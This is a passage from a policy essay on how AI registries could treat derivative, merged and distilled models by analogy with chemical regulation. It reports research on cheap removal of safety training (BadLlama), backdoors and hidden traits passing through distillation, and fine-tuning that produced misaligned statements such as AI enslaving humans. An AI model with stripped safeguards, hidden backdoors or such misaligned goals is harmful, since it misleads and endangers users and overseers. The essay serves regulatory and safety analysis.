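The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most explicit clause about derivative models. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in March 2026, and it is not law. A covered company that built its model on another covered company's model, even through an API, would have to publish a link to the base model's disclosures and make its own disclosures about any significant change. This would supply the information about parent models that the 2024 registration form leaves out.

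The clause applies only if both companies qualify. A company might qualify because its model has more than 10 million monthly users or performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. Fully open-source models are exempt from the disclosure rules, so somebody who built on one might have nothing to link to.

### A worked example

A common approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. A base model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take:

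6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

One third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Now suppose that a start-up fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, which is about as much text as 750 novels:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The start-up's training compute is one 50,000th of the EU's threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the one-third test depends here only on the amount of training data. The start-up would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

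If the start-up could not estimate the base model's compute, the EU's fallback threshold for models without systemic risk would apply. That threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/63 of the threshold for a start-up that knows the figure. The fine-tune would still use only about 1/800 of the compute needed to reach it.

| Rule | Legal status in December 2026 | Would this fine-tune count as a new model or create duties for the start-up? |
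|---|---|---|
| 2024 family rule | Proposal | No provision for outsiders' modifications |
| EU one-third guideline | Non-binding guidance on a law that the Commission can enforce | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No, and the base model is also too small |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, and the base model is also too small |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, and the base model is also too small |
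| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Bill | Only if both companies qualify as covered |

This is probably the right result for a customer-service assistant, but the calculation would be the same if the 100 million tokens taught the model to help with cyberattacks.

### When to regulate downstream developers directly

Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with risky modifications. A government could put duties on downstream developers, put duties on the original developer, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

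Rules for the original developer spare thousands of small businesses from regulation. The developer might have to monitor its customers, limit what they can change, or test how the model behaves after fine-tuning. Many of these measures are impractical once the weights are open. The regulator may also have no power over the person who made a dangerous modification. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company from doing.

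Direct rules for downstream developers solve these problems but require a much larger regulator. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Some of those customers could disable a safeguard without noticing, or have too little access to the model to repair it. Liability law avoids deciding in advance who is covered, but it works only after somebody is harmed, and the victim may struggle to prove that the developer was careless.

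Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, then requiring original developers to account for likely modifications. They would add direct rules for downstream developers only if modified models still cause enough harm. So far they have found few verified cases of such harm, perhaps partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. Waiting for evidence makes sense for small, frequent harms, but less for a biological attack, where the first case might be the one the rule was supposed to prevent.

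If direct rules do become necessary, Williams and colleagues suggest deciding who is covered in three steps:

1. Check whether the law already regulates the original model. If it doesn't, the downstream developer has no duties.
2. Check whether the downstream developer intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way. If so, the developer is covered.
3. If not, check whether the developer has some other reason to think that the risk could be unacceptable. The original developer may have warned against this kind of change, for example, or the modified model may be much better at tasks in a high-risk field. Heavy use of compute could also count.

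A covered developer would register and state which model it modified, what it changed and what it plans to do with the result. It would also have to show that the modification does not create an unacceptable risk, or that it has added enough protection. It could do this by showing that the original developer's safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe, still holds.

Aviation has long had a similar arrangement. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues describe how a company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate, which requires testing how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes get lighter treatment, while a fundamental redesign may require certification as a new aircraft. As with nanoforms in the EU, the modifier has to supply evidence about what is different but doesn't have to prove everything again.

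### What each trigger would miss

The choice of trigger matters more than whether the law calls the result a "new model". Possible triggers include a large amount of compute, a rise in dangerous capability, a deliberate change to safeguards, and any change to the weights. These triggers give very different results for some typical modifications.

| Modification | Over a third of original compute | Rise in dangerous capability | Safeguards knowingly altered | Any change of weights |
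|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune for customer service | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cheap removal of safety training, as in BadLlama | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small fine-tune on virology data | No | Possibly | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tune that weakens safeguards by accident | No | No | No | Yes |
| Same weights, connected to new software tools | No | Possibly | No | No |

**Compute** is the easiest trigger to apply because a developer can usually estimate it before starting. It also burdens the fewest people. The Commission expects that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

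Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Because such techniques also use little compute, they could change a model significantly without reaching one third of the original compute, the point at which the Commission expects a significant change.

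Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Williams and colleagues suggest that a first threshold might be 10% of the compute that brings a base model under regulation. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this gives 10^24, still about 24,000 times more than the start-up used. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards, when that takes little compute, would also cover ordinary fine-tunes, which can take just as little. Developers could also stop just short of any threshold. If three companies successively added 30% of the base model's compute each, the final model would have had 90% more training, and arguably none of them would have become a provider.

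**Capability** is closer to what regulators care about. If a modification enables a model to help design a virus, the model deserves attention however little the modification cost. But nobody can measure the improvement until after the modification, and every developer might have to run tests to find out whether the rule applies. General benchmarks, which many developers already run, would keep the cost down but might not test for the dangerous skill. A capability trigger also misses changes like BadLlama, which remove safeguards without adding abilities.

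**Changed safeguards** would cover BadLlama without affecting most businesses, which have no reason to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons. Of the four, this trigger best balances the danger it covers against the number of people it burdens. But it leaves out developers who weaken safeguards without realising it, and dangerous modifications of a model that never had safeguards. Meta, for example, released Llama 2 both as a chatbot with safety training and as a raw base model without it. Somebody who trained the raw version on harmful material would have no safeguards to alter. The third step in Williams and colleagues' proposed test might cover this person, but it depends on what the developer had reason to believe, which is difficult for an inspector to prove.

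**Any change of weights** is the nearest equivalent to molecular identity. A computer can tell in moments whether two files are identical, which leaves little room for argument, and China's filing system for generative AI services uses this trigger. The trigger misses people who improve a model by connecting it to other software without changing the weights. Its main defect, however, is that it covers nearly every other modification. Even quantisation, which rounds the weights so that a model fits on a smaller computer, changes the file while often leaving the model's behaviour much the same. Requiring a safety assessment for each such change would burden hundreds of thousands of people to find a small number of dangerous models.

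If a trigger is broad, the duty it imposes can be light. EPA asked companies for information about nanoscale forms without making them apply for permission again. Similarly, a registry could ask anyone who distributes a model with changed weights to name its parent, and require safety assessments only from those who alter safeguards or train on dangerous material. Honest developers could name the parent in a minute. Someone who makes a model like BadLlama probably wouldn't register it, but the authorities could then punish that failure without first having to prove that the model had caused harm.

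## What happens to merged, distilled and combined models?

A registry that records a model's parent must allow for more than one. A merged model has at least two parents. A distilled model learns from a teacher model whose weights its developer may never have had, and a finished product may run several models at once. Chemical regulators routinely deal with combinations, because most people buy chemicals as paints, glues and plastics.

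### Mixtures

Under TSCA, the treatment of a combination depends on whether its ingredients react. EPA's *Inventory Representation for Products Containing Two or More Substances* (2015) calls a combination of substances that don't react a "formulated mixture". The mixture itself needs no premanufacture notice and does not go on the Inventory, but EPA treats any unlisted ingredient as a new substance. A paint maker can therefore combine ten listed ingredients into a new paint without telling EPA, but an eleventh, unlisted ingredient has to go through the review for new substances first.

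If the ingredients react, the product is generally a separate substance, and its maker must notify EPA unless the Inventory already lists it. According to the Environmental Law Institute, however, a combination made by a reaction still counts as a mixture if none of its ingredients is new and the company could have made it without the reaction.

REACH also requires registration of the substances in a mixture, not the mixture itself. This works only if the seller knows the ingredients and has checked them. In a recent enforcement project, inspectors from 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). The project was targeted, so the rate across all imports may be lower.

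Neither law generally requires a company to test the mixture itself before selling it, so interactions between ingredients can go unnoticed. For instance, a mild solvent can carry a more toxic ingredient through the skin. EU officials have discussed a "mixture assessment factor", an extra safety margin for people's exposure to several chemicals at once, but its future is unclear.

### Polymers

Plastics and other polymers consist of long molecules that manufacturers build by linking small ones, called monomers. The United States treats polymers like any other substance, and EPA lists them on the Inventory, though many are exempt. The EU registers the monomers instead.

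The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance for monomers and polymers* (2023) gives two reasons for exempting polymers from registration. There may be too many to register, and their molecules are generally of low concern because they are so large. The EU can still restrict a polymer that turns out to be dangerous. But as Chemexcil, an Indian chemical exporters' association, explains, manufacturers generally don't have to give the agency information about the polymer's own properties, apart from its hazard classification and labelling.

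The registration may therefore describe something very different from the product. Vinyl chloride causes cancer, for example, but many people drink water from pipes made of PVC, its polymer. Switzerland has a similar exemption but adds a light reporting duty based on the polymer itself. According to the Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *Polymers* (2024), companies must generally report a polymer classified as dangerous within three months of first selling it.

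REACH's drafters expected the EU to revisit the exemption for polymers once someone found a practicable and cost-efficient way to select which ones to register. The Commission had been working on this. *Upcoming REACH Polymer Regulations*, by the testing company Charles River, estimated that about 200,000 polymers would need notification and up to 30,000 might need registration. In April 2026 the Commission dropped its revision of REACH. The flame retardant trade association pinfa concludes that the polymer plans are abandoned or postponed. Chemical industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

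Registering only base models would be like registering only monomers and not the polymers made from them. The EU has a physical reason to expect a polymer to be less hazardous than its monomers, since very large molecules don't easily enter living cells. There is no comparable reason to expect a derivative model to be safer than its base, and BadLlama was more dangerous than its base. The argument that there are too many to register does apply to AI models. But the EU adopted REACH twenty years ago and still hasn't worked out which polymers to register, so an AI registry that exempted derivatives until it found a way to choose among them might leave them unregistered for a long time.

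### Adapters and products with several parts

An adapter that its maker ships beside the base model closely resembles a mixture, because anyone can take the two apart again. The best-known method, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base's weights alone and adds a correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for each table of weights that the adapter changes:

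W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the original table. B and A are much thinner tables that the maker trains, r (the rank) is their width, and α controls the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Nief and colleagues switched adapters on and off at individual words while a model was running, and the behaviour they were studying largely appeared when the adapters were on and disappeared when they were off.

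If an AI registry copied TSCA's mixture rule, an adapter's maker would have to notify the registry even if the base were registered, because the adapter is an unlisted ingredient. This seems right, since an adapter could remove a model's safety training. But unlike a toxic solvent, an adapter does nothing until somebody attaches it to a base. A safety test would have to cover the pair, and the result might not hold for the same adapter on another base.

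The maker could also add the correction to the base's weights permanently and publish a single file. If the rule depended on whether the parts were separate, merging them would turn a mixture into a new model without changing how it behaves. TSCA's exception for reactions suggests that the law should treat both versions alike, because the maker could have got the same result by shipping the two parts side by side.

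Many commercial products combine several models. An assistant might use a small model to sort incoming questions, a large one to answer them and another to screen the answers. It might also have a search engine that retrieves the company's documents and a tool that runs code. The seller could list each model and its registration, but the search engine and the code tool are not models and would not be on the register, even though connecting them may be what makes the assistant useful to a hacker. The seller can also replace a model overnight, so customers would need to keep checking the list.

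Importers usually have to certify that their chemicals comply with TSCA, but according to the Environmental Law Institute, they need to do so for chemicals that are part of a manufactured article only if a specific rule or order requires it. An AI registry could not make the same exception, because the proposed user duty relies on phone makers and similar companies to check the models inside their products.

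### Merges

A chemistry fine-tune and a Spanish fine-tune of the same base model can be merged by averaging their weights. Real models have billions of weights, but three are enough to show what happens.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Chemistry fine-tune | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Spanish fine-tune | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Merge (average of the two fine-tunes) | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.5 |

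The merged model gets half of the chemistry model's change to the first weight and half of the Spanish model's change to the second. The two models changed the third weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, so its value in the merged model is the same as in the base model.

The parents can't be identified from the merge alone, because models with weights of (1.1, 2.5, −0.9) and (1.3, 2.1, −0.1) would have produced the same average. Working out one parent requires having the other and knowing the proportions (2 × 1.2 − 1.4 = 1.0 for the first weight). A merge is therefore more like a reaction product than a mixture, and under TSCA's logic it would need its own notice.

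A merged model is worth examining directly because it can outperform its parents. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes an experiment that began with an equal merge of related models, including specialists in mathematics, coding and logic. After 62 more training steps with the specialists as teachers, the resulting model beat every specialist on one reasoning test and two coding tests. Its ancestors' test results would therefore have understated its abilities. The experiment also shows how complicated ancestry can become, since the same specialists contributed both weights and teaching.

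The parents of a merged model are usually fine-tunes of the same base, because averaging works best when their weights are aligned. In that case, the base's registration applies to the merge through both parents. Any conflict over which parent should govern the merge is between the fine-tunes, which a register of base models wouldn't list.

If a merged model's parents were listed, the law could apply the conditions of the parent with the largest share, but a model that contributes a tenth of the average might supply the dangerous skill. Treating the merge as registered if any parent is registered would be worse, because somebody could average a suspended model with a registered one and sell the result. Applying every parent's conditions would prevent this, but suspending one popular fine-tune could then take thousands of harmless merges off the market.

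A reasonable compromise would apply every parent's conditions by default and let the maker remove a condition by testing the merged model. REACH gives downstream users a similar option when their supplier hasn't assessed a use. Somebody would still have to track the parents, and the list grows quickly when people merge models that are themselves merges. With two parents per merge, a model can have 32 ancestors five generations back.

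### Distillation without shared weights

Someone who distils a model can start from an unrelated base model or from random numbers. An inspector who compared the resulting file with the original model's would then find no connection.

Chemical law offers little guidance on distilled models. If a company studies a rival's solvent and designs a different molecule that does the same job, EPA reviews the new molecule and has no reason to ask which product inspired it. An AI regulator could likewise test each distilled model without asking which model it came from. That may not be enough, because since 2025 several groups of researchers have found that distilled models also learn things their developers didn't mean to teach them.

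Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal.
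2. They had it continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. They threw out any answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those lists. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on lists from a teacher with no favourite animal.
5. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

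The students often shared their teacher's preferences, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. With Alibaba's Qwen model, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the other student. A trait also passed through lists of chess moves, but less strongly. Cloud and colleagues had found that misaligned behaviour, which matters more to a regulator than a preference for an animal, could also spread this way.

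A teacher model's bias does not pass consistently to its students. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and Ministral showed almost no effect. But inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal the bias. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights, so the changes that make the student's numbers more like the teacher's also make it more like the teacher in other ways. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, showed an extreme version in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the student only on the teacher's responses to random noise, and it still acquired some of the teacher's ability to read digits,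 provided that both had started with the same weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much it matters that the teacher and student share a starting point. They used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, and counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

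| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
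| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but a shared base makes it much stronger and more reliable. The medians also don't show some large effects. In one run, two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order produced a rise of 61 points.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports a clearer case of transfer between unrelated models. The experimenters told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of that name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a student based on Google's Gemma ranked GPT first when asked about its identity. Preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly between the two model families.

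Nief and colleagues are more sceptical. They found that the effect depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the instructions placed before each question. In one test, a student named wolves 50% of the time when those instructions matched the ones used in training and 13% of the time without them. An untrained model named wolves 9% of the time. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so it is not limited to adapters. But Nief and colleagues are probably right that it is fragile, and nobody can yet predict from two models' ancestry whether a given trait will pass between them.

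The method of distillation matters too. A student can learn from the teacher's text alone, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which contain much more information. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examined teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse to answer. The backdoor passed to students only weakly through text, but substantially more strongly through probabilities.

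These results are a reason to record a model's teachers as well as its base. If a registered model turns out to have a hidden flaw, the authorities would want to know which other models learned from it, and they should look first at those that share its base and those that trained on its output probabilities. But they could use the record only to decide which models to test. Suspending every student along with its teacher would be hard to justify, because many students won't have inherited the flaw.

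### The 2026 distillation disputes

Such a record would work only if developers declared their teacher models, and American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of hiding theirs. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, published a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

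In June Anthropic made a more specific accusation in a letter to the US Senate's banking committee. It alleged that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models between late April and early June, mainly to copy their skill at software engineering and long, multi-step tasks. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, gives the letter's details, citing the Financial Times. If the exchanges were spread evenly, each account had about 1,150, or fewer than 30 a day. A busy programmer could easily have that many, which may help to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

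The argument intensified in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had packed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, is the US government's fullest public account of the alleged campaigns. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms allegedly gained access through cloud providers, resellers that hide customers' details and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".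 The agencies recommended defensive measures to American companies. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to using it to extract restricted capabilities in breach of the developers' terms.

Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

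The published figures are not enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's disclosures, which attribute campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. The number of exchanges shows how much text a company collected, but not how much that text improved its model.

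The disputes show why a registry may not learn which models were trained on another model's answers. Anthropic can see suspicious accounts but not which model their owners trained on the answers. The company that trained the model knows, but if it used fake accounts to hide from Anthropic, it is unlikely to name Claude on a government form. According to Martindale, a developer can also avoid the teacher model's servers altogether by buying other people's conversations with that model.

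Even honest developers would struggle with a question about teacher models. The web is now full of AI-written text, so almost any new model trained on web data has learned something from ChatGPT and its competitors. If developers had to list every model whose outputs were in their training data, nearly all would give the same long, useless list. It would make more sense to ask only about outputs that they deliberately collected or bought for training, above some minimum amount. Developers could answer that from their own records.

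## Does registering the base show how its derivatives will behave?

If an AI registry holds test results for a base model, officials will want to use them to judge its derivatives. That works only if the developer tested the base properly and the results still apply after somebody has changed the model. Chemical regulators often have no tests of a substance and have to judge it by tests of a similar one, and they have had trouble with both conditions for decades.

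### Notices without tests

TSCA doesn't require companies to test a new substance before they notify EPA. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites EPA's estimate that most premanufacture notices included no test data and only about 15% included health or safety tests. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* cites an EPA evaluation that found 85% of notices had no data on health effects and 67% had no health or environmental data. According to Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, more than 95% had no data on toxicity to wildlife.

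Companies had good reasons not to test. Some tests take over a year, some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a company that tested would have to report any hazard it found.

The 2024 registry design would give AI developers a similar incentive not to test, because its form doesn't require any particular test. A laboratory that tests its model and finds it has some skill at designing viruses must report that on the form, while a competitor that didn't test can leave the field blank. The largest laboratories test their models anyway, so the problem would probably be worst among the smaller organisations that train specialised models in high-risk fields.

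The 2016 reform of TSCA did not add a standard set of tests. Companies still only have to submit test data they already have, according to EPA's *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA*. But EPA now has to restrict a substance it doesn't know enough about, so missing data are a bigger problem for the company than before.

### Predicting from similar substances

When EPA has no tests of a new substance, it looks for tested substances with a similar molecular structure and predicts that the new one will behave like them. For instance, if a new solvent differs from a well-studied one by a single carbon atom, EPA can use the studies of the older solvent. EPA has turned many of these comparisons into computer models. It may need to predict more than 150 attributes for a single chemical.

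The predictions are good for some properties and poor for others. In 1993 EPA and the EU compared EPA's predictions with test results that companies had submitted in Europe. EPA's methods reliably identified substances that break down slowly in the environment, but were worse at identifying those that break down readily. In 2001 the paint and chemicals company PPG Industries checked the models' predictions for polymers. GAO reports that the predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout, but wrong about effects on algae growth in about a quarter of cases.

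Predictions are occasionally far off. Denison writes that EPA's models underestimated the toxicity of dichloroacetyl chloride to aquatic life by a factor of about a thousand, and that there were few validated models for long-term harm to health, such as effects on reproduction. EPA updates its models as new test results arrive, so the current versions are probably better than the ones in these examples.

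EPA told GAO that it used the models to decide which substances needed a closer look, and that the models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. At the time, only about a fifth of notices went on to a full review. It makes sense to examine a substance because it resembles something dangerous, since a false alarm creates only some extra work. Clearing a substance because nothing in the files suggests a problem is riskier.

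EPA treated health and environmental risks differently in one review that Denison describes, of a new carbon nanotube submitted without any test data. Other nanotubes were known to act like asbestos, so EPA required a health test and some restrictions. It had no comparable evidence of environmental harm and expected no significant environmental effects. It therefore required no environmental tests, even though it had no environmental data on this nanotube either.

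### Dossiers without adequate data

REACH was supposed to solve the problem of missing tests, because a company without the required data may not sell its substance. The German Environment Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) checked whether companies had supplied the data. They began with substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) then covered those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has also checked dossiers, and some of its results appear in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* and Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).

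| Who checked | Dossiers | Share with inadequate data |
|---|---|---|
| German Environment Agency and BfR | 1,814 for substances of 1,000 tonnes or more | 58% failed at least one of seven requirements, and 27% failed two or more |
| Oertel and colleagues | 500 for substances of 100 to 1,000 tonnes, drawn at random from 2,053 | At least 46% failed at least one of eight requirements |
| ECHA, up to the end of 2013 | Over 1,000, mostly not chosen at random | 69% |
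| ECHA, in 2016 | 183 | About 91% |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the samples and methods differ. The share of dossiers that failed at least one of the eight requirements could also be higher than 46%, which is the failure rate for the requirement on toxicity to wildlife alone.

Oertel and colleagues could not reach a verdict on an average of 31% of the entries they checked. For entries on reproductive effects, they judged only 14% adequate and could not decide about 76%. They were specialists and had the files, but these cases needed a deeper analysis than the project allowed.

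Many inadequate dossiers got through because, before registering a substance, ECHA checks only that the dossier is complete and that the company has paid the fee. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), ECHA manually checked about 31% of dossiers in 2025 and issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones. It completed only 190 of the more thorough checks on whether the data meet the legal requirements. Soon after the EU adopted REACH, Denison warned in *Not That Innocent* (2007) that a company might sell a new substance indefinitely without any government review of its data.

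REACH also lets companies replace a required test with other evidence, partly to spare animals. Oertel and colleagues found accepted standard tests for only 12% of the entries they screened. In 57%, the company relied on substitute data or an argument for leaving the test out. The most common substitute was "read-across", using test results from a similar substance.

About 61% of the read-across arguments met the requirements, 17% did not, and the auditors could not decide on the rest. To pass, a company had to give an appropriate justification and include an acceptable study of the similar substance. The auditors did not check whether the scientific reasoning was right, so some of the 61% may be wrong.

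Other faults were more basic. *REACH Compliance*, from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), lists two that were common in the first audit: studies that did not follow the appropriate guidelines, and tests of a material that did not match the registered substance. An AI developer could easily do the equivalent of the second by testing one version of a model and releasing a later one.

Registrants' data improved when ECHA pressed for information. In 2013, 64% of registrants supplied what it had asked for, and the share rose in 2014, according to CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014*. In 30 cases, registrants supplied the information only after national enforcement authorities became involved.

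In its latest review of REACH, ECHA reports that the quality of dossiers has improved (EU Transition Pathways, *Sectorial reports*). But ECHA still lists the availability and quality of data among the main difficulties, along with companies that don't update their registrations (SpecialChem, *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*, 2026).

An AI registry that only checked whether developers had filled in every field would probably collect a similar mixture of good and bad entries. To do better, it would need staff who can judge an evaluation, and the power to suspend a model whose developer won't supply a proper one.

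### How fine-tuning changes behaviour

Judging a fine-tune by tests of its base is like read-across in chemistry, which predicts a substance's hazards from tests of similar substances. It looks more promising for models, because a fine-tune usually shares nearly all of its training with its base. But a small amount of further training can change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

*SafeGene* (2026) compares models from five families before and after fine-tuning for four ordinary tasks. The average attack success rate, meaning how often attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded, rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. The fine-tuned models also reached about 90% accuracy on their new tasks, so a developer who tested only task performance would have been satisfied.

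The effect of fine-tuning on a particular model's safety is hard to predict. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores varied surprisingly when they made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Two start-ups that fine-tune the same base for the same purpose could therefore get different results, and neither could safely rely on the other's tests. A registry should also be wary of a score from a single run.

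Narrow training can have much broader effects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

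In a comparison run, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had users request it for a computer security class. The broader misbehaviour did not appear. An inspector who looked only at the code in the two datasets would have expected the same result from both.

A safety score alone can also mislead. If fine-tuning damages a model so badly that it writes nonsense, it will give few useful answers to dangerous questions and may look safe. Another model might refuse as often as its base but be better at chemistry, so its occasional harmful answers are more useful to a criminal. Williams and colleagues note that a developer can improve a model for a legitimate purpose and still make it easier to misuse.

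*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring safety and capability together. Its experiments were all in English and used only one kind of fine-tuning, so the pattern may differ in other languages or with other kinds of fine-tuning. It also cites research that found changes in safety when a model retrieves documents before answering.

If a registry did accept a base's test results for a derivative, it could require a justification for the comparison, as REACH does. The start-up that makes a bank's customer-service assistant could run a short set of standard safety tests on the finished model several times and report any large change from the base's results. That would cost far less than evaluating the assistant from scratch and would catch many accidental losses of safety, though it would miss new skills that the standard tests don't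 cover.

The number of derivatives would still be a problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a census of small open-weight text models on Hugging Face, in which four bases had about 2,700 tagged derivatives. The experimenters looked more closely at a few fine-tunes of each base, choosing models with good public documentation. So we can't use their sample to estimate how common a loss of safety is among the other derivatives, many of which may have no useful documentation.

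### Safeguards that survive modification

A downstream developer can repair some of the damage. *SafeGene*, a reusable adapter that restores safe behaviour in fine-tuned models, reduced attack success in every model family tested. Average accuracy on the models' own tasks stayed almost the same, at 90.12% compared with 90.06%. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch for fine-tuned open-weight models that needs no further training.

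These tools would suit the start-up, which never meant to weaken anything. They wouldn't stop someone who wants a model without safeguards, because that person can leave the tools out.

A developer can make deliberate misuse harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of biological text, three times as much as the start-up in the earlier example used for its fine-tune.

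The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on viruses without making the model noticeably worse at most jobs, but a model that has never seen code with security flaws would be poor at programming.

Still, the results suggest that a base model's entry could usefully include what the developer filtered out and how much further training the model withstood in tests before that knowledge came back. Officials would learn more about possible derivatives from this than from the number of harmful requests the original model refuses.

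### Harmful derivatives in circulation

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories of language models that people had modified to weaken or remove their safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 of these models and some unmodified ones with unsafe requests. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models.

The count overstates how many different models are available, because people often repackage the same model to run on different computers. A repository is also not evidence of harm. Some users want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss drugs frankly, and security researchers have their own reasons for using one. But anyone with worse intentions can download the same files.

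The harm is clearer with image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report that they searched two large model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 models made to produce pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models targeted women, and many came with signs that their makers intended them for sexual images. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

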